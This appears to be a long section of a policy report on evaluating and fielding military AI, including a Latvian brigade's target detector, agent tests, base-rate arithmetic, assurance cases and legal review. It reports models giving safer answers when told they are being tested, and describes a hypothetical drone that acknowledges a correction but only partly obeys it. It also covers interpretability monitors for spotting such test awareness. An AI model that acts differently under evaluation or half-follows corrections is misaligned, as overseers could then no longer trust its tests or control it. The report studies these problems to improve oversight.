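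Testers can change one fact at a time to learn what affects a model's answer, without relying on the model's explanation. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) did this with 20 models, which rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The experiment set each of five factors to high or low: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. The chance of success had the largest effect in 17 models, and the number of civilian victims had the largest effect in the other three.

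Chupilkin asked only for a numerical rating. The headquarters could also ask for reasons and compare them with the ratings. If a model's stated reasons put civilians first but its ratings mainly followed the chance of success, staff would know not to rely on the reasons. For an agent, staff can also compare its stated plan with the log of its searches and commands. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep readable records of a model's reasoning. These records would give investigators useful leads, but would not prove why the model gave its answer.

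Some newer tools examine a model's internal activity directly. Anthropic has trained its Claude models to translate that activity into readable text, and has found material in that text that does not appear in the model's output. Such a translation might reveal that a model had detected the commander's preference without mentioning it in its written reasons.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that by December 2026 the company was running monitors based on such translations. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence, and has moved away from trying to explain models completely. A headquarters would also need access to the model's internals, which a supplier that sells only the model's answers may not provide. For now, the headquarters can use these tools to look for problems, but finding none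 is weak evidence that none exist.

### Answers that change under test

Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added to the start of each prompt. The average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. If testers had set a limit of 10, the average would have passed only with the added sentence.

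The sentence also made the number of civilian victims the largest factor in 12 models, up from three. This was mainly because the chance of success and domestic support had less influence, while the average change in the relative weight of civilian victims was too small to distinguish from zero. Testers who looked only at the lower scores might have concluded that the models gave more weight to civilian victims, when they had mostly become less responsive to the arguments for war.

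The sentence is unusually direct, and the experiment doesn't show how models respond to subtler signs of a test or that any model intended to deceive. But a real test may contain many such signs, such as invented place names or an unrealistically tidy crisis. If a model's answers depend on these signs, good test results may not carry over to real use.

The headquarters can make tests harder for the model to recognise by using old messages from real exercises, including their typing errors and irrelevant details. It can also run the same cases with and without telling the model that it is being tested, and report both results. Testers with access to the model's internals could look for activity linked to recognising a test. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the researcher Neel Nanda described Anthropic's study of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example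 of practical interpretability work.

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents. If a model can tell when it is being tested, monitoring becomes more important because the audit may have recorded behaviour that occurs only during audits.

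### Tests proposed for command agents

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes a test of whether an agent understands its orders. Operators write typical instructions and record what they mean by each one. A red team then prepares manipulated settings, with planted intelligence or false sensor data, and testers compare the agent's reading of each instruction with the recorded meaning. They rate the difference, *d*, from 0 for the same meaning to 1 for a completely different one. The score for *N* instructions is

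1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *N*

Suppose the brigade's staff write "secure the bridge" and record that they mean "keep it intact until our engineers arrive". In a test without false reports, the agent interprets the order that way. The red team then adds a false report that enemy tanks are about to cross, and the agent interprets the same order as permission to destroy the bridge. A new threat can justify a new plan, but it should not change how the agent interprets the order. If the threat makes the order unworkable, the agent should ask the staff.

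An average could hide this failure. If the agent reads 99 instructions perfectly and gets this one completely wrong, it scores 0.99. The headquarters should therefore report results from clean and manipulated settings separately and set a limit on dangerous misreadings that applies however good the average is. Officers will disagree about *d*, for example about how far "block the bridge" is from "destroy the bridge", so several should rate each answer independently.

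Sahoo also proposes testing whether an agent obeys corrections by dividing the change in its behaviour by the change the operator wanted. To pass, an agent would need a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones. In a hypothetical mission, false sensor data cause three surveillance drones to identify a valuable target near a river crossing. The commander tells the drones to disregard it. One acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time elsewhere, so its ratio is 0.4 and it fails. Operators would also send small, harmless corrections during real missions that the agent could not distinguish from ordinary orders. This could reduce the effect of agents recognising that they are being tested, but Sahoo reports no trial of any of these methods.

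Richard and colleagues recommend testing narrow claims instead of claims about the whole system. The headquarters could show, for example, that its agent finds at least 95% of the reports about enemy bridging equipment in six named databases, and that it cannot send commands to drones. Testers could check the first claim against reports that analysts had already searched by hand, and the second by trying to make the agent send a command. Each result would have an expiry date and a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

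| Test | Status in published work |
|---|---|
| Ask the same question many times | Tried on public models in simulated crises |
| Change the country, the wording or one fact | Tried on public models |
| Tell the model that it is a test | Tried on 20 models, with one sentence |
| Ask a crowd of users to look for faults | Tried by the Pentagon on medical chatbots |
| Compare officers' decisions with and without the software's options | Suggested here for the brigade |
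| Compare the intended and actual reading of orders, in clean and manipulated settings | Proposed by Sahoo |
| Measure how far an agent obeys corrections | Proposed by Sahoo |
| Test narrow claims about a command agent, with expiry dates | Proposed by Richard and colleagues |

Researchers have mostly tested models that answer questions, and most proposed tests for agents that act have not been tried publicly. The headquarters therefore has a better basis for approving an assistant that summarises reports and links each statement to its source than for approving an agent that redirects drones. It could start by letting the agent suggest new flight paths while an officer sends the commands, then use the log to count how often officers had to correct the agent.

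## Comparing the risks across operational contexts

Once the Latvian brigade has a working detector, other units will ask for it. An artillery regiment may want to search for armour near the front, and a border force may want to watch a quiet frontier in peacetime. The same weaknesses may matter in one mission but not in the other, so assessors have to compare missions as well as systems.

### Seventy-five contexts

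One scheme for comparing missions comes from the Netherlands. Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, call it the Military AI Responsibility Contextualization (MARC) framework. Meerveld is an officer in the Royal Netherlands Air Force and Lindelauf is a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy. They describe each mission by three things:

- its domain, which is land, sea, air, space or cyberspace
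- its type, which is offensive or defensive and either kinetic (using physical force) or non-kinetic, or else service and support
- the phase of conflict, which is peace, high-intensity warfare or the "grey zone" of hostile acts between the two

Five domains, five types of operation and three phases combine to make 75 contexts. For instance, software that protects a power grid from foreign hackers before a war falls under the cyberspace domain, the defensive non-kinetic type and the grey zone phase. Meerveld and Lindelauf think NATO's principles apply in every context but require different things in each.

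Their main example compares what transparency requires under the sea and in space. An autonomous underwater vehicle has to find mines despite currents, changes in salinity and noise from ships and marine life. It can only estimate how likely an object is to be a mine, and it may have to steer away before anyone can advise it. An error can sink a ship. The vehicle's operators need confidence levels, explanations they can use in real time and a safe fallback. A satellite follows a fairly predictable orbit, and its operators usually have hours or days to decide whether to move it to avoid debris. An error can destroy the satellite and scatter more debris, which endangers other countries' satellites for years. The satellite's operators need traceable calculations, a validated model and audits before and after the mission.

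These differences come more from the two tasks than from the domains, sea and space. A navy that surveys a harbour a month before its ships arrive has weeks to review the sonar data, while the operator of a satellite under attack may have only minutes. An assessor who knew only the domain could easily choose the wrong kind of transparency.

Two uses in the same context can also need different decisions. Searching an enemy assembly area and watching a road far behind it are both land operations in a high-intensity war, and both might support the same artillery, but targets could be a hundred times as common in the assembly area. None of the three dimensions covers how common targets are, what the opponent knows about the model or how long an analyst has to check an alert.

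Meerveld and Lindelauf acknowledge that real missions cross the boundaries between contexts, and suggest combining contexts when they do. The brigade's detector crosses one because its camera is in the air and its targets are on the ground. When the neighbouring battalion starts choosing targets from the detector's alerts, the type of operation also changes, from support to offensive kinetic. The framework is probably most useful for spotting such changes, because a move to another of the 75 contexts is a clear reason to reopen an assessment.

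The brigade can't use MARC to decide whether the detector is good enough, because Meerveld and Lindelauf set no thresholds and don't rank the contexts by danger. They want officers, engineers, lawyers and ethicists to work through the contexts together and store their guidance in an online repository. They also propose a database of military AI incidents that would distinguish minor sensor errors from failures such as a lethal weapon's misfire. Both would help, but someone would still have to choose the error limits. The journal version, *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, October 2025), also presents MARC as a structure for making assessments, not as a pass-or-fail standard.

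In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) sort military AI systems into decision support, weapons, support for operations and administration, and argue that a criticism of one type often doesn't apply to another. For example, a drone that loses contact with its operator raises problems that payroll software doesn't. They leave context aside to keep their article short, but say it usually matters far more than the system itself to whether a use is permissible.

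### One detector at the front and on a border

The artillery regiment and the border force each give the detector 10,000 images a day. All the numbers in this example are invented. The detector recognises 90% of the images that contain a target (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Near the front, 10% of the images contain a target, so it raises 900 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and 91% of its alarms are right. On the border, only 0.1% of the images contain a target, so it raises nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, and only 8% of its alarms are right.

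This is label shift again, and a short formula shows how strong its effect is:

correct alarms / false alarms = (images with targets / images without) × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

The last fraction, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often the detector flags a target than something harmless. Here it is 0.9/0.01, or 90. Near the front, there is one image with a target for every nine without, so correct alarms outnumber false ones by ten to one. On the border, the ratio is one to 999, so false alarms outnumber correct ones by about eleven to one. Correct and false alarms are equally common when one image in 91 contains a target, and if targets are rarer than that, most of this detector's alarms will be false.

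*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how good a tool has to be. If 1% of cases are real, the tool needs a likelihood ratio of at least 99 for half its alarms to be right. At the border, where 0.1% are real, it would need 999. A detector with 90% sensitivity would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per 1,100 harmless images, about one-eleventh as many as the detector considered here. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but usually lead to more missed targets, as *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) points out.

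These results tend to surprise people. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning et al., 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, yet physicians often put the figure at 80%. A border commander who hears that the detector is "90% accurate" could make the same mistake.

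A detection system can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each image needs about 28 hours to look at all 10,000. Checking 109 alarms at two minutes each takes less than four hours and can find nine of the ten targets. Kraus (2026) describes a similar case from Maven's early years in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. More than half of Maven's detections were wrong, but during one raid an algorithm flagged a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

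Now suppose that bad weather lowers the detector's sensitivity to 60% and an opponent puts out decoys that cause 100 extra false alarms a day. The regiment has 40 hours of analysts' time a day, enough to check 1,200 alarms, while the border force has four hours, enough for 120.

| Conditions | Alarms at the front | Share correct | Hours to check | Alarms on the border | Share correct | Hours to check |
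|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 990 | 91% | 33 | 109 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Bad weather | 690 | 87% | 23 | 106 | 6% | 3.5 |
| Clear weather, decoys | 1,090 | 83% | 36 | 209 | 4% | 7.0 |
| Bad weather, decoys | 790 | 76% | 26 | 206 | 3% | 6.9 |

The border force fails first, as soon as the decoys appear. A hundred extra alarms add only a tenth to the regiment's work but nearly double the border force's, to 209 alarms, of which its analyst can check only 120. If the analyst picks them at random, they will include about five of the nine real targets that the detector found, so the decoys will cause the analyst to miss about four.

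The harm from bad weather is less visible. Near the front, missed targets rise from 100 to 400, but analysts have ten hours less work, so a commander who looked only at the workload could mistake this for a quiet day.

The result would be different if nobody checked the alarms. If the regiment fired at every alarm, it would attack 90 places without a target each day, even in clear weather and without decoys. A border force that sent a patrol to every alarm would make about 100 wasted trips. The regiment's alarms are far more reliable than the border force's, but its use would be unacceptable even in clear weather, because firing by mistake can kill people.

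The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every real target they check, which is optimistic when most alarms are false. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport baggage screeners are also prone to it, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

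Real targets make up 8% of the border force's alarms, between the two levels in Wolfe's experiment, and decoys lower the share to 4%. So the decoys take up the analyst's time and may also make the analyst more likely to dismiss a real tank. The effect might be smaller here, since the detector shows analysts where to look. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, note that targets make up well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks. A trial in which half the alarms are real would therefore overstate how well border analysts perform.

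### Six uses compared

Other military uses differ just as much in rarity, the opponent and the time available. *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation* compares Israeli and Iranian systems by function and looks at how speed and scale affect human control. It leaves out logistics and maintenance, but they belong in an assessor's comparison because armed forces also use AI for them. The table's entries are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

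| Use | Dominant risk | Opponent's opportunity | Time for review | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and logistics | Bias, because rare faults have few examples | Low, mostly through suppliers and data | Hours to weeks | A needless inspection, or a missed crack that brings down an aircraft |
| Peacetime surveillance | Bias, made worse by rare targets | Moderate, with months to watch and adapt | Hours to days | Wasted patrols, a missed build-up or a false report during a crisis |
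| Mine-hunting | Bias between different waters and seabeds | Moderate, with little feedback | Weeks before ships arrive, seconds once they are there | A diver's time, or a lost ship |
| Air defence | Attack, mainly with decoys and large raids | High, with quick feedback | Seconds to minutes | A missile that gets through, or a friendly or civilian aircraft shot down |
| Urban targeting | Bias against people, which limited interpretability can hide | Moderate, by imitating civilians | Days for a building, minutes for a moving vehicle | Civilian deaths |
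| Network defence | Attack | Very high, with almost constant feedback | Less than a second to block, hours to investigate | Stolen data, or essential services cut off by mistake |

The safest use of military AI is probably ordering spare parts for maintenance. Inspection is harder because cracks are rare. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) warns that people who use image software to inspect structures can read too much into an alarm because they forget how rare damage is. If one aircraft panel in 1,000 has a crack, about eleven in twelve alarms from a detector like the border force's would be false. That is tolerable as long as mechanics look at each flagged panel before replacing it. But if they get used to false alarms and stop looking, a crack the detector found is as dangerous as one it missed. Mechanics do have an advantage over most other users,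 because nobody is trying to hide the cracks from them.

On a peacetime border, an opponent can park old trucks and inflatable tanks on its own side for months and watch which of them bring patrols to the fence. The border force has time to check any single alarm, but not hundreds every day. A false report may only waste fuel in an ordinary week but do much more harm during a crisis. The limit on unconfirmed reports should therefore depend on the political situation as well as on the detector.

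Mine-hunters can reasonably accept far more false alarms than most users. If a dive costs $5,000 and a ship $500 million, sending a diver is worthwhile whenever the chance that an object is a mine exceeds one in 100,000, even before counting the crew's lives. An underwater detector would therefore be very useful even if only 8% of its alarms were mines. Missed mines are the bigger worry, and a detector that works well on sand may not work well on mud. The opponent can choose mines with unusual shapes but rarely learns how a detector responded to them, so it has a harder time adapting than an opponent who can watch which decoys a drone circles.

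Conditions also vary within the sea domain. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, told The Wire China in 2026 that one drop of spray can interfere with tracking on a vessel with a single camera. A second camera might help more than a better model. In 2023, US forces began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale, and they later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson said accuracy was still not where anyone would want it, despite the enormous amount of data. A unit bound for those waters would need test results from its own cameras in rough seas as well as results from good photographs of ships.

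In air defence, the proportion of aircraft that are hostile changes from one hour to the next. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* indicates how large the attacks have become. Suppose 300 hostile drones and missiles attack while ten friendly aircraft are in the same sky. A system with the same error rates as the detector would correctly identify 270 of the attackers and mistake a friendly aircraft for one about once in ten raids. More than 99.9% of its alarms would be right, but if there were a raid every night and the system fired automatically, it would target about three friendly aircraft a month. On a quiet day with one hostile drone among 1,000 aircraft, about eleven in twelve of the same system's alarms would be false.

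A crew could therefore have good reason to allow automatic fire during a raid and forbid it an hour later. The crew would also need separate protection for friendly aircraft, such as a corridor where the system can't fire, because a high share of correct alarms doesn't make losing a pilot acceptable. Jamming and debris also confuse sensors, which could change the error rates during a raid, so testers should measure those rates in simulated raids as well as in quiet skies.

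*Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security*, a review of AI for defence decisions, gives missile defence as an example of a problem that plays out over minutes and procurement as one that takes years. A procurement officer can ask for a second opinion, but an air-defence crew has little time to check anything during a raid and has to rely on checks made beforehand.

In urban targeting, the time for review depends heavily on the number of targets. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, says investigative reporters found that Israel's Habsora system recommended more bombing sites in Gaza than human analysts could match, including the homes of junior operatives. Staff might have days to study one building, but not if the software adds another hundred every morning. Volume was a problem for Maven's users too. Kraus reports that on its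 busiest day, a US corps passed 267 possible targets to Ukraine with Maven's help, and one officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Checking 267 targets at two minutes each would take one person almost nine hours.

Software that selects people is likely to have a much lower likelihood ratio than a tank detector, because the difference between a fighter and a civilian often isn't visible. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* estimates a ratio of 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk score used in American criminal justice. If targeting software did equally well in a district where 1% of the residents were fighters, about 24 of every 25 people it flagged would not be fighters. Predicting violence and recognising fighters are different tasks, so targeting software's ratio could be higher or lower. But an armed force should have to show that its software does much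 better than this before using it to choose targets.

Face recognition has a similar problem because each search involves so many comparisons. Wood and colleagues report that Clearview AI, a company that has offered its face recognition to Ukraine, claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media. They say the software's overall reliability is unclear. If such software wrongly matched two different people only once in ten million comparisons, one search through 2 billion images would still return about 200 wrong matches. An investigator with a week to check the results could reasonably start from them, but relying on them would be dangerous at a checkpoint where soldiers have a minute to decide.

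The rarity of real threats and the risk of adversarial attack are both severe problems in network defence. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that intrusion detection needs a very low false-alarm rate because nearly everything on a network is harmless. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning methods still raised false alarms on around 1% of harmless events, and only a few got down to 0.1%. Newer tools may be better, but if a headquarters' computers run a million commands a day and ten are malicious, even a 0.1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

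*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reports far more false alarms than expected from software that looked for attackers misusing a computer's own legitimate tools. It recommends that such software not raise alerts directly, or at least that it filter out commands known to be harmless. The filter saves time, but an intruder who learns which commands it excludes can imitate them.

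The short time for review makes these risks worse. Meerveld and Lindelauf point out that people often can't approve each action of a program that defends a network, so they have to control it through its design, its limits and a record of what it did. A program that protects a power grid must also stop intruders without cutting off civilian services. The grid's owner could decide how much the program can do alone based on the likely harm from a false alarm, letting it block one suspicious account but requiring a person's approval to disconnect a substation.

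### How the three risks combine

Testers often measure bias, resistance to attack and interpretability separately, but an opponent can use one weakness to make another worse. Suppose a detector misses 10% of tanks in farmland and 40% in villages. If half the tanks are in each, it misses 25% overall. An opponent who discovers the difference can move every tank into the villages, and the detector will then miss 40%, even though its error rate in each setting hasn't changed. The opponent doesn't need a special pattern or access to the model to do this.

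Whether an average error rate is useful therefore depends on who or what decides where the targets are. A mechanic can use an average across all panels, because cracks don't move to the panels the software inspects badly, but a brigade should plan on the rate in the worst conditions its opponent can choose. The gap between the average and worst-case rates also indicates how much the opponent would gain from learning about it, so an army has some reason to keep detailed bias results secret, even though its own commanders and allies need them.

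Measures against bias can also create openings for attack. The Latvian brigade sets a very low limit on how many ambulances its detector may flag. If engineers meet that limit by teaching the model to ignore any vehicle with a red cross, an opponent could hide rocket launchers from it by painting red crosses on them, though this would be unlawful. The brigade should keep its protection for ambulances, since dropping it would endanger patients. Its testers could try launchers with false markings to find out whether analysts can recognise them in the video.

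People's biases can add to the software's. von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people online to diagnose fictional patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed version made it harder for participants to judge when to rely on the AI, and its bias and their tendency to neglect a disease's rarity reinforced each other. With the balanced version, participants got better at judging this over time. The study was small and its participants were not experts, so it gives no error rate for military analysts. But armed forces often train detectors on far more tanks than will appear in use. A detector that reports too many tanks could compound the errors of analysts who forget how rare tanks are.

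Attacks that hide something from the software are especially hard for people to correct. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* discusses attacks on image recognition at the start of the targeting process, when forces are still trying to find and locate the enemy. If the software misses a launcher at that stage, the analyst gets no alarm and no second drone goes to look. The article also distinguishes between securing a model and securing the whole system it belongs to. For the brigade, this means that even a perfect check of every alarm would not catch the launchers the software missed.

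Limited interpretability makes it harder to work out why a detector's output has changed. Suppose a regiment's detector normally finds 900 targets a day, and one rainy morning the number drops to 600. The rain may have obscured some targets, the opponent may have hung new camouflage nets, or a third of the tanks may have left. All three would look the same in the log, and the detector's confidence scores might be as high as before.

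The regiment can tell these explanations apart without understanding how the model works internally. It can drive some of its own tanks under the drone in the same rain. If the detector finds 60% of them instead of the usual 90%, the weather probably explains the drop. If it still finds 90%, analysts can search a random sample of the images that caused no alarm. Many hidden tanks in the sample would suggest that the nets are fooling the detector, while very few would suggest that the tanks have gone. This check would fail if the nets also fooled the analysts, so the regiment might need radar as well.

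Weaknesses that are tolerable separately can be unacceptable in combination. Suppose the border force requires its analyst to find at least half of the targets each day. In bad weather alone, the analyst finds six out of ten. With decoys alone, the analyst has time to find about five. In bad weather with decoys, the detector finds six, but the analyst can check only 120 of its 206 alarms and so finds between three and four. The system would have passed separate tests for weather and decoys, so testers should try the two together, with the number of analysts the border force will have in practice.

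## Deciding whether to field the system, and monitoring it afterwards

The Latvian brigade has tested its detector in ordinary traffic, against a red team and with its own analysts. Its commander can approve the detector, approve it with restrictions, return it to the developer, or reject it. The table gives invented results and, for each one, the highest error rate consistent with it at 95% confidence. The commander should compare that rate, not the measured one, with the limit.

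| Test | Errors | Measured rate | Could be as high as | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered targets missed | 40 in 400 passes | 10% | 13% | 15% |
| Civilian vehicles flagged | 24 in 4,000 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1% |
| Ambulances flagged | 0 in 900 | 0% | 0.33% | 0.1% |
| Launchers under nets missed | 24 in 40 passes | 60% | 73% | 15% |

The detector passes the first two tests. It made no errors in 900 views of ambulances, but that is too few to show that it meets the limit. It clearly fails with nets, which the brigade expects its opponent to use, so the commander can't approve it for the use the brigade wrote down.

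Rejecting the detector also has a downside, because analysts without it can watch fewer drones. The UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), lets a team argue that an AI system is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. The comparison has to test both under the same conditions, because the detector may beat unaided analysts on open roads but do worse than them in farmyards, where crews hide launchers under nets.

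The commander could therefore approve the detector for finding vehicles on the move and leave the search of farmyards and tree lines to analysts. Nobody should treat an area as clear just because the detector raised no alert there.

Approval with limits works if the unit can recognise the bad conditions and avoid them. Analysts can tell a road from a farmyard, but they can't predict which lorry the detector will misread. Returning the detector makes sense if engineers know the cause of a failure and can probably fix it, or if testers need more data. The commander should reject it if it fails in conditions the unit can't avoid on the job and nobody has a fix. The British directive also forbids using AI where uncertainty in the assurance process itself creates too much risk.

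### How much testing supports a claim

After *n* error-free trials, the brigade's 3/*n* rule gives an approximate 95% upper bound on *p*, the share of ambulances that a detector wrongly flags. The probability of no errors in *n* independent views is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. It is about 1% for 300 views and 0.1% for 3,000.

If the detector makes even one error, testers need many more views to show that its error rate is below 0.1%. They need about 4,700 views with one error and about 6,300 with two. This is one reason Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, expect that some military AI will need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases, whereas a physical system might need few.

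A strict test can also reject good systems. A detector that flags 0.05% of ambulances, half the rate the brigade allows, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 views without an error. If testers used 10,000 views and allowed four errors, they could still support the 0.1% claim, and this detector's chance of passing would rise to 44%.

Repeated attempts make it easier to pass the 3,000-view test by luck. A detector that flags 0.1% of ambulances has a 5% chance of passing on a single attempt. If a developer submits five versions with this error rate, the chance that at least one passes is 23%. The test report should therefore list failed attempts as well as the successful one.

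All these figures apply only to the mix of conditions in the test. Three thousand views of ambulances in June provide little evidence of how the system will perform in November. A sensible default is to assume that a system will perform worse in real use than in tests. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a study for the US Navy, argue that this is necessarily so, because a data set can cover only part of the world. However, there can be exceptions, since testers can make a trial harder than real use.

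A bound on the miss rate from random trials can fail completely against an opponent who chooses the conditions. If a detector misses every launcher parked against a metal barn, and 0.3% of the passes in a random trial involve such a launcher, testers who make 300 passes have a 41% chance of never seeing this failure. If they don't see it, they would report a miss rate below 1%, which would be correct for launchers parked at random. But an opponent who learned about the barns could park every launcher beside one, and the detector would miss them all. A red team that looks for such places would help more than additional random passes.

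### The assurance case and residual risk

Those deciding whether to field a system need an argument that connects the test results to their decision. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Pentagon's AI office and its research partners, recommends an assurance case. This is a structured argument like a safety case but with a broader main claim, that the system will do what its users intend, within its defined scope and throughout its life, without unacceptable risks. A system meant to find tanks would not meet this claim if it were harmless but failed to find them.

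The brigade could divide its main claim into smaller ones:

- The detector finds enough vehicles on roads. The evidence is the 400 passes.
- False alerts about ambulances almost never lead to a proposed strike. The evidence is the 900 views and a trial of the second drone.
- Analysts have time to check every alert. The evidence is an exercise with the planned number of drones.
- The brigade will notice if performance falls. The evidence is a trial in which testers secretly make the detector worse.

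An argument can sometimes make up for a missing result, as with the claim about ambulances. The detector may flag up to 0.33% of ambulances. If analysts correctly identify 30 out of 30 ambulances in video from the second drone, they might still misidentify up to about 10%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, at most 0.033% of ambulances would be both flagged and misidentified. But a muddy tarpaulin over the red cross could fool both the detector and the analysts, so the 30 ambulances in the trial should be the ones that came closest to triggering an alert.

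Kapusta and colleagues also want to connect reviews that specialists now conduct separately. In one example, a cybersecurity team looks for familiar software flaws in a robot, and a safety board checks its mechanical parts. Both are satisfied, but neither has tested whether a printed pattern could make the robot swerve. If someone had to defend the claim that the robot moves safely when an enemy is present, the missing test would be easier to spot.

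People can also use an assurance case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. The brigade can reduce this danger by paying a separate team to argue against approval.

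There is no agreed standard for judging whether an assurance case is good enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports that stakeholders in a German project struggled to find objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict. *MAA RN 2025 04* (2025), a notice from the Military Aviation Authority, Britain's military air-safety regulator, warns that the risks from AI may be hard to quantify in a safety case. It relies on the design of the surrounding system for protection. For example, ordinary software could block any AI command that would overstress an aircraft's wings.

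Kapusta and colleagues define a system as "assured" only once the relevant stakeholders have accepted the case. One commander may accept evidence that another refuses, so a named person has to take responsibility for the residual risk. National rules determine how senior that person must be. The signed decision should list the remaining risks, such as failing to detect launchers under nets, and state when the approval expires. The developer shouldn't sign, because it profits from approval. The villagers who live near the targets have no say, which is one reason the law sets limits that no commander can waive.

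### Legal review

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". It binds every NATO member except the United States and Türkiye, which have not joined the Protocol. The Pentagon reviews weapons under its own rules.

The article doesn't prescribe a procedure or require states to publish their findings. Reviewers usually ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. Test results matter most for the last question. A drone that attacks whatever the detector marks clearly needs a review. It is less clear whether the brigade's surveillance detector counts as a means of warfare, but the argument for a review is stronger if a unit uses its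 alerts to choose targets.

Reviewers judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. They don't have to consider every possible misuse, which would make a review impossible because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. They must, however, consider the conditions the army expects. If the brigade's statement of intended use mentions villages, nets and 30 seconds per alert, a review based on empty fields and unlimited time would be inadequate. Because the article covers "some" circumstances as well as all, reviewers can approve a weapon for attacks on ships at sea but forbid its use in a harbour full of ferries.

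Opacity makes the review harder. A reviewer can use physics to estimate where an artillery shell will land at untested ranges, but has no comparable way to predict what a trained detector will do in an unfamiliar town. The reviewer's conclusion should therefore cover only conditions similar to those in the tests.

A weapon that keeps learning after approval may no longer be the one the lawyers reviewed. The simplest solution is to freeze the model during operations and treat each update as a modification. Lawyers could agree in advance that an update needs no new review if it keeps the same target types and stays within set error limits, but one that adds a new target type would need a review.

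Lawyers also need access to the evidence. SIPRI (2026) describes military procurement, which includes testing and acceptance, as one of the ways states carry out their legal obligations. If the contract doesn't give the army access to the developer's test data, its lawyers may have to rely on the developer's marketing material.

### Limits that can make a weak system acceptable

Limits work best when equipment enforces them. If the detector shouldn't operate outside eastern Latvia, engineers can make it switch off at the boundary. A limit on target types is easy to enforce if the types look different. Software can suppress all alerts except those for tanks, but it can't reliably suppress alerts for ambulances that the detector has mistaken for tanks.

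A second sensor can reduce false alerts but may increase misses. The detector misses 10% of uncovered targets and flags 0.6% of civilian vehicles. Suppose a radar misses 10% of the same targets and flags 5% of civilian vehicles, and its errors are unrelated to the detector's. If both sensors must agree to raise an alert, they flag 0.03% of civilian vehicles but miss 19% of targets, which is over the brigade's limit. If either can raise an alert, they miss 1% of targets but flag about 5.6% of civilian vehicles. The brigade would probably do better to keep the detector's alerts and use the radar to decide which ones to check first.

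Requiring human confirmation is a common way to limit a system. Automation bias can weaken this check, and Kroll and Berzins warn that supervisors can also lose track of which mode a system is in. A commander should therefore rely on human confirmation only as far as it proved effective in a trial with tired analysts and a realistic number of alerts.

Time limits on approval help because they force someone to review the decision. If the approval expires on 30 September and the software stops working that day, the brigade has to make a new decision before the weather changes. An expiry date that is only written in a file is easy to miss. However, a commander needs a way to override the automatic shutdown in an emergency, and the system should record each override.

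### Detecting drift and misuse

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI, requires a project to plan how it will monitor a system after fielding and to set criteria for when to test it again. Testers must also support timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in the system's inputs. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, so a headquarters using a language model would need other guidance.

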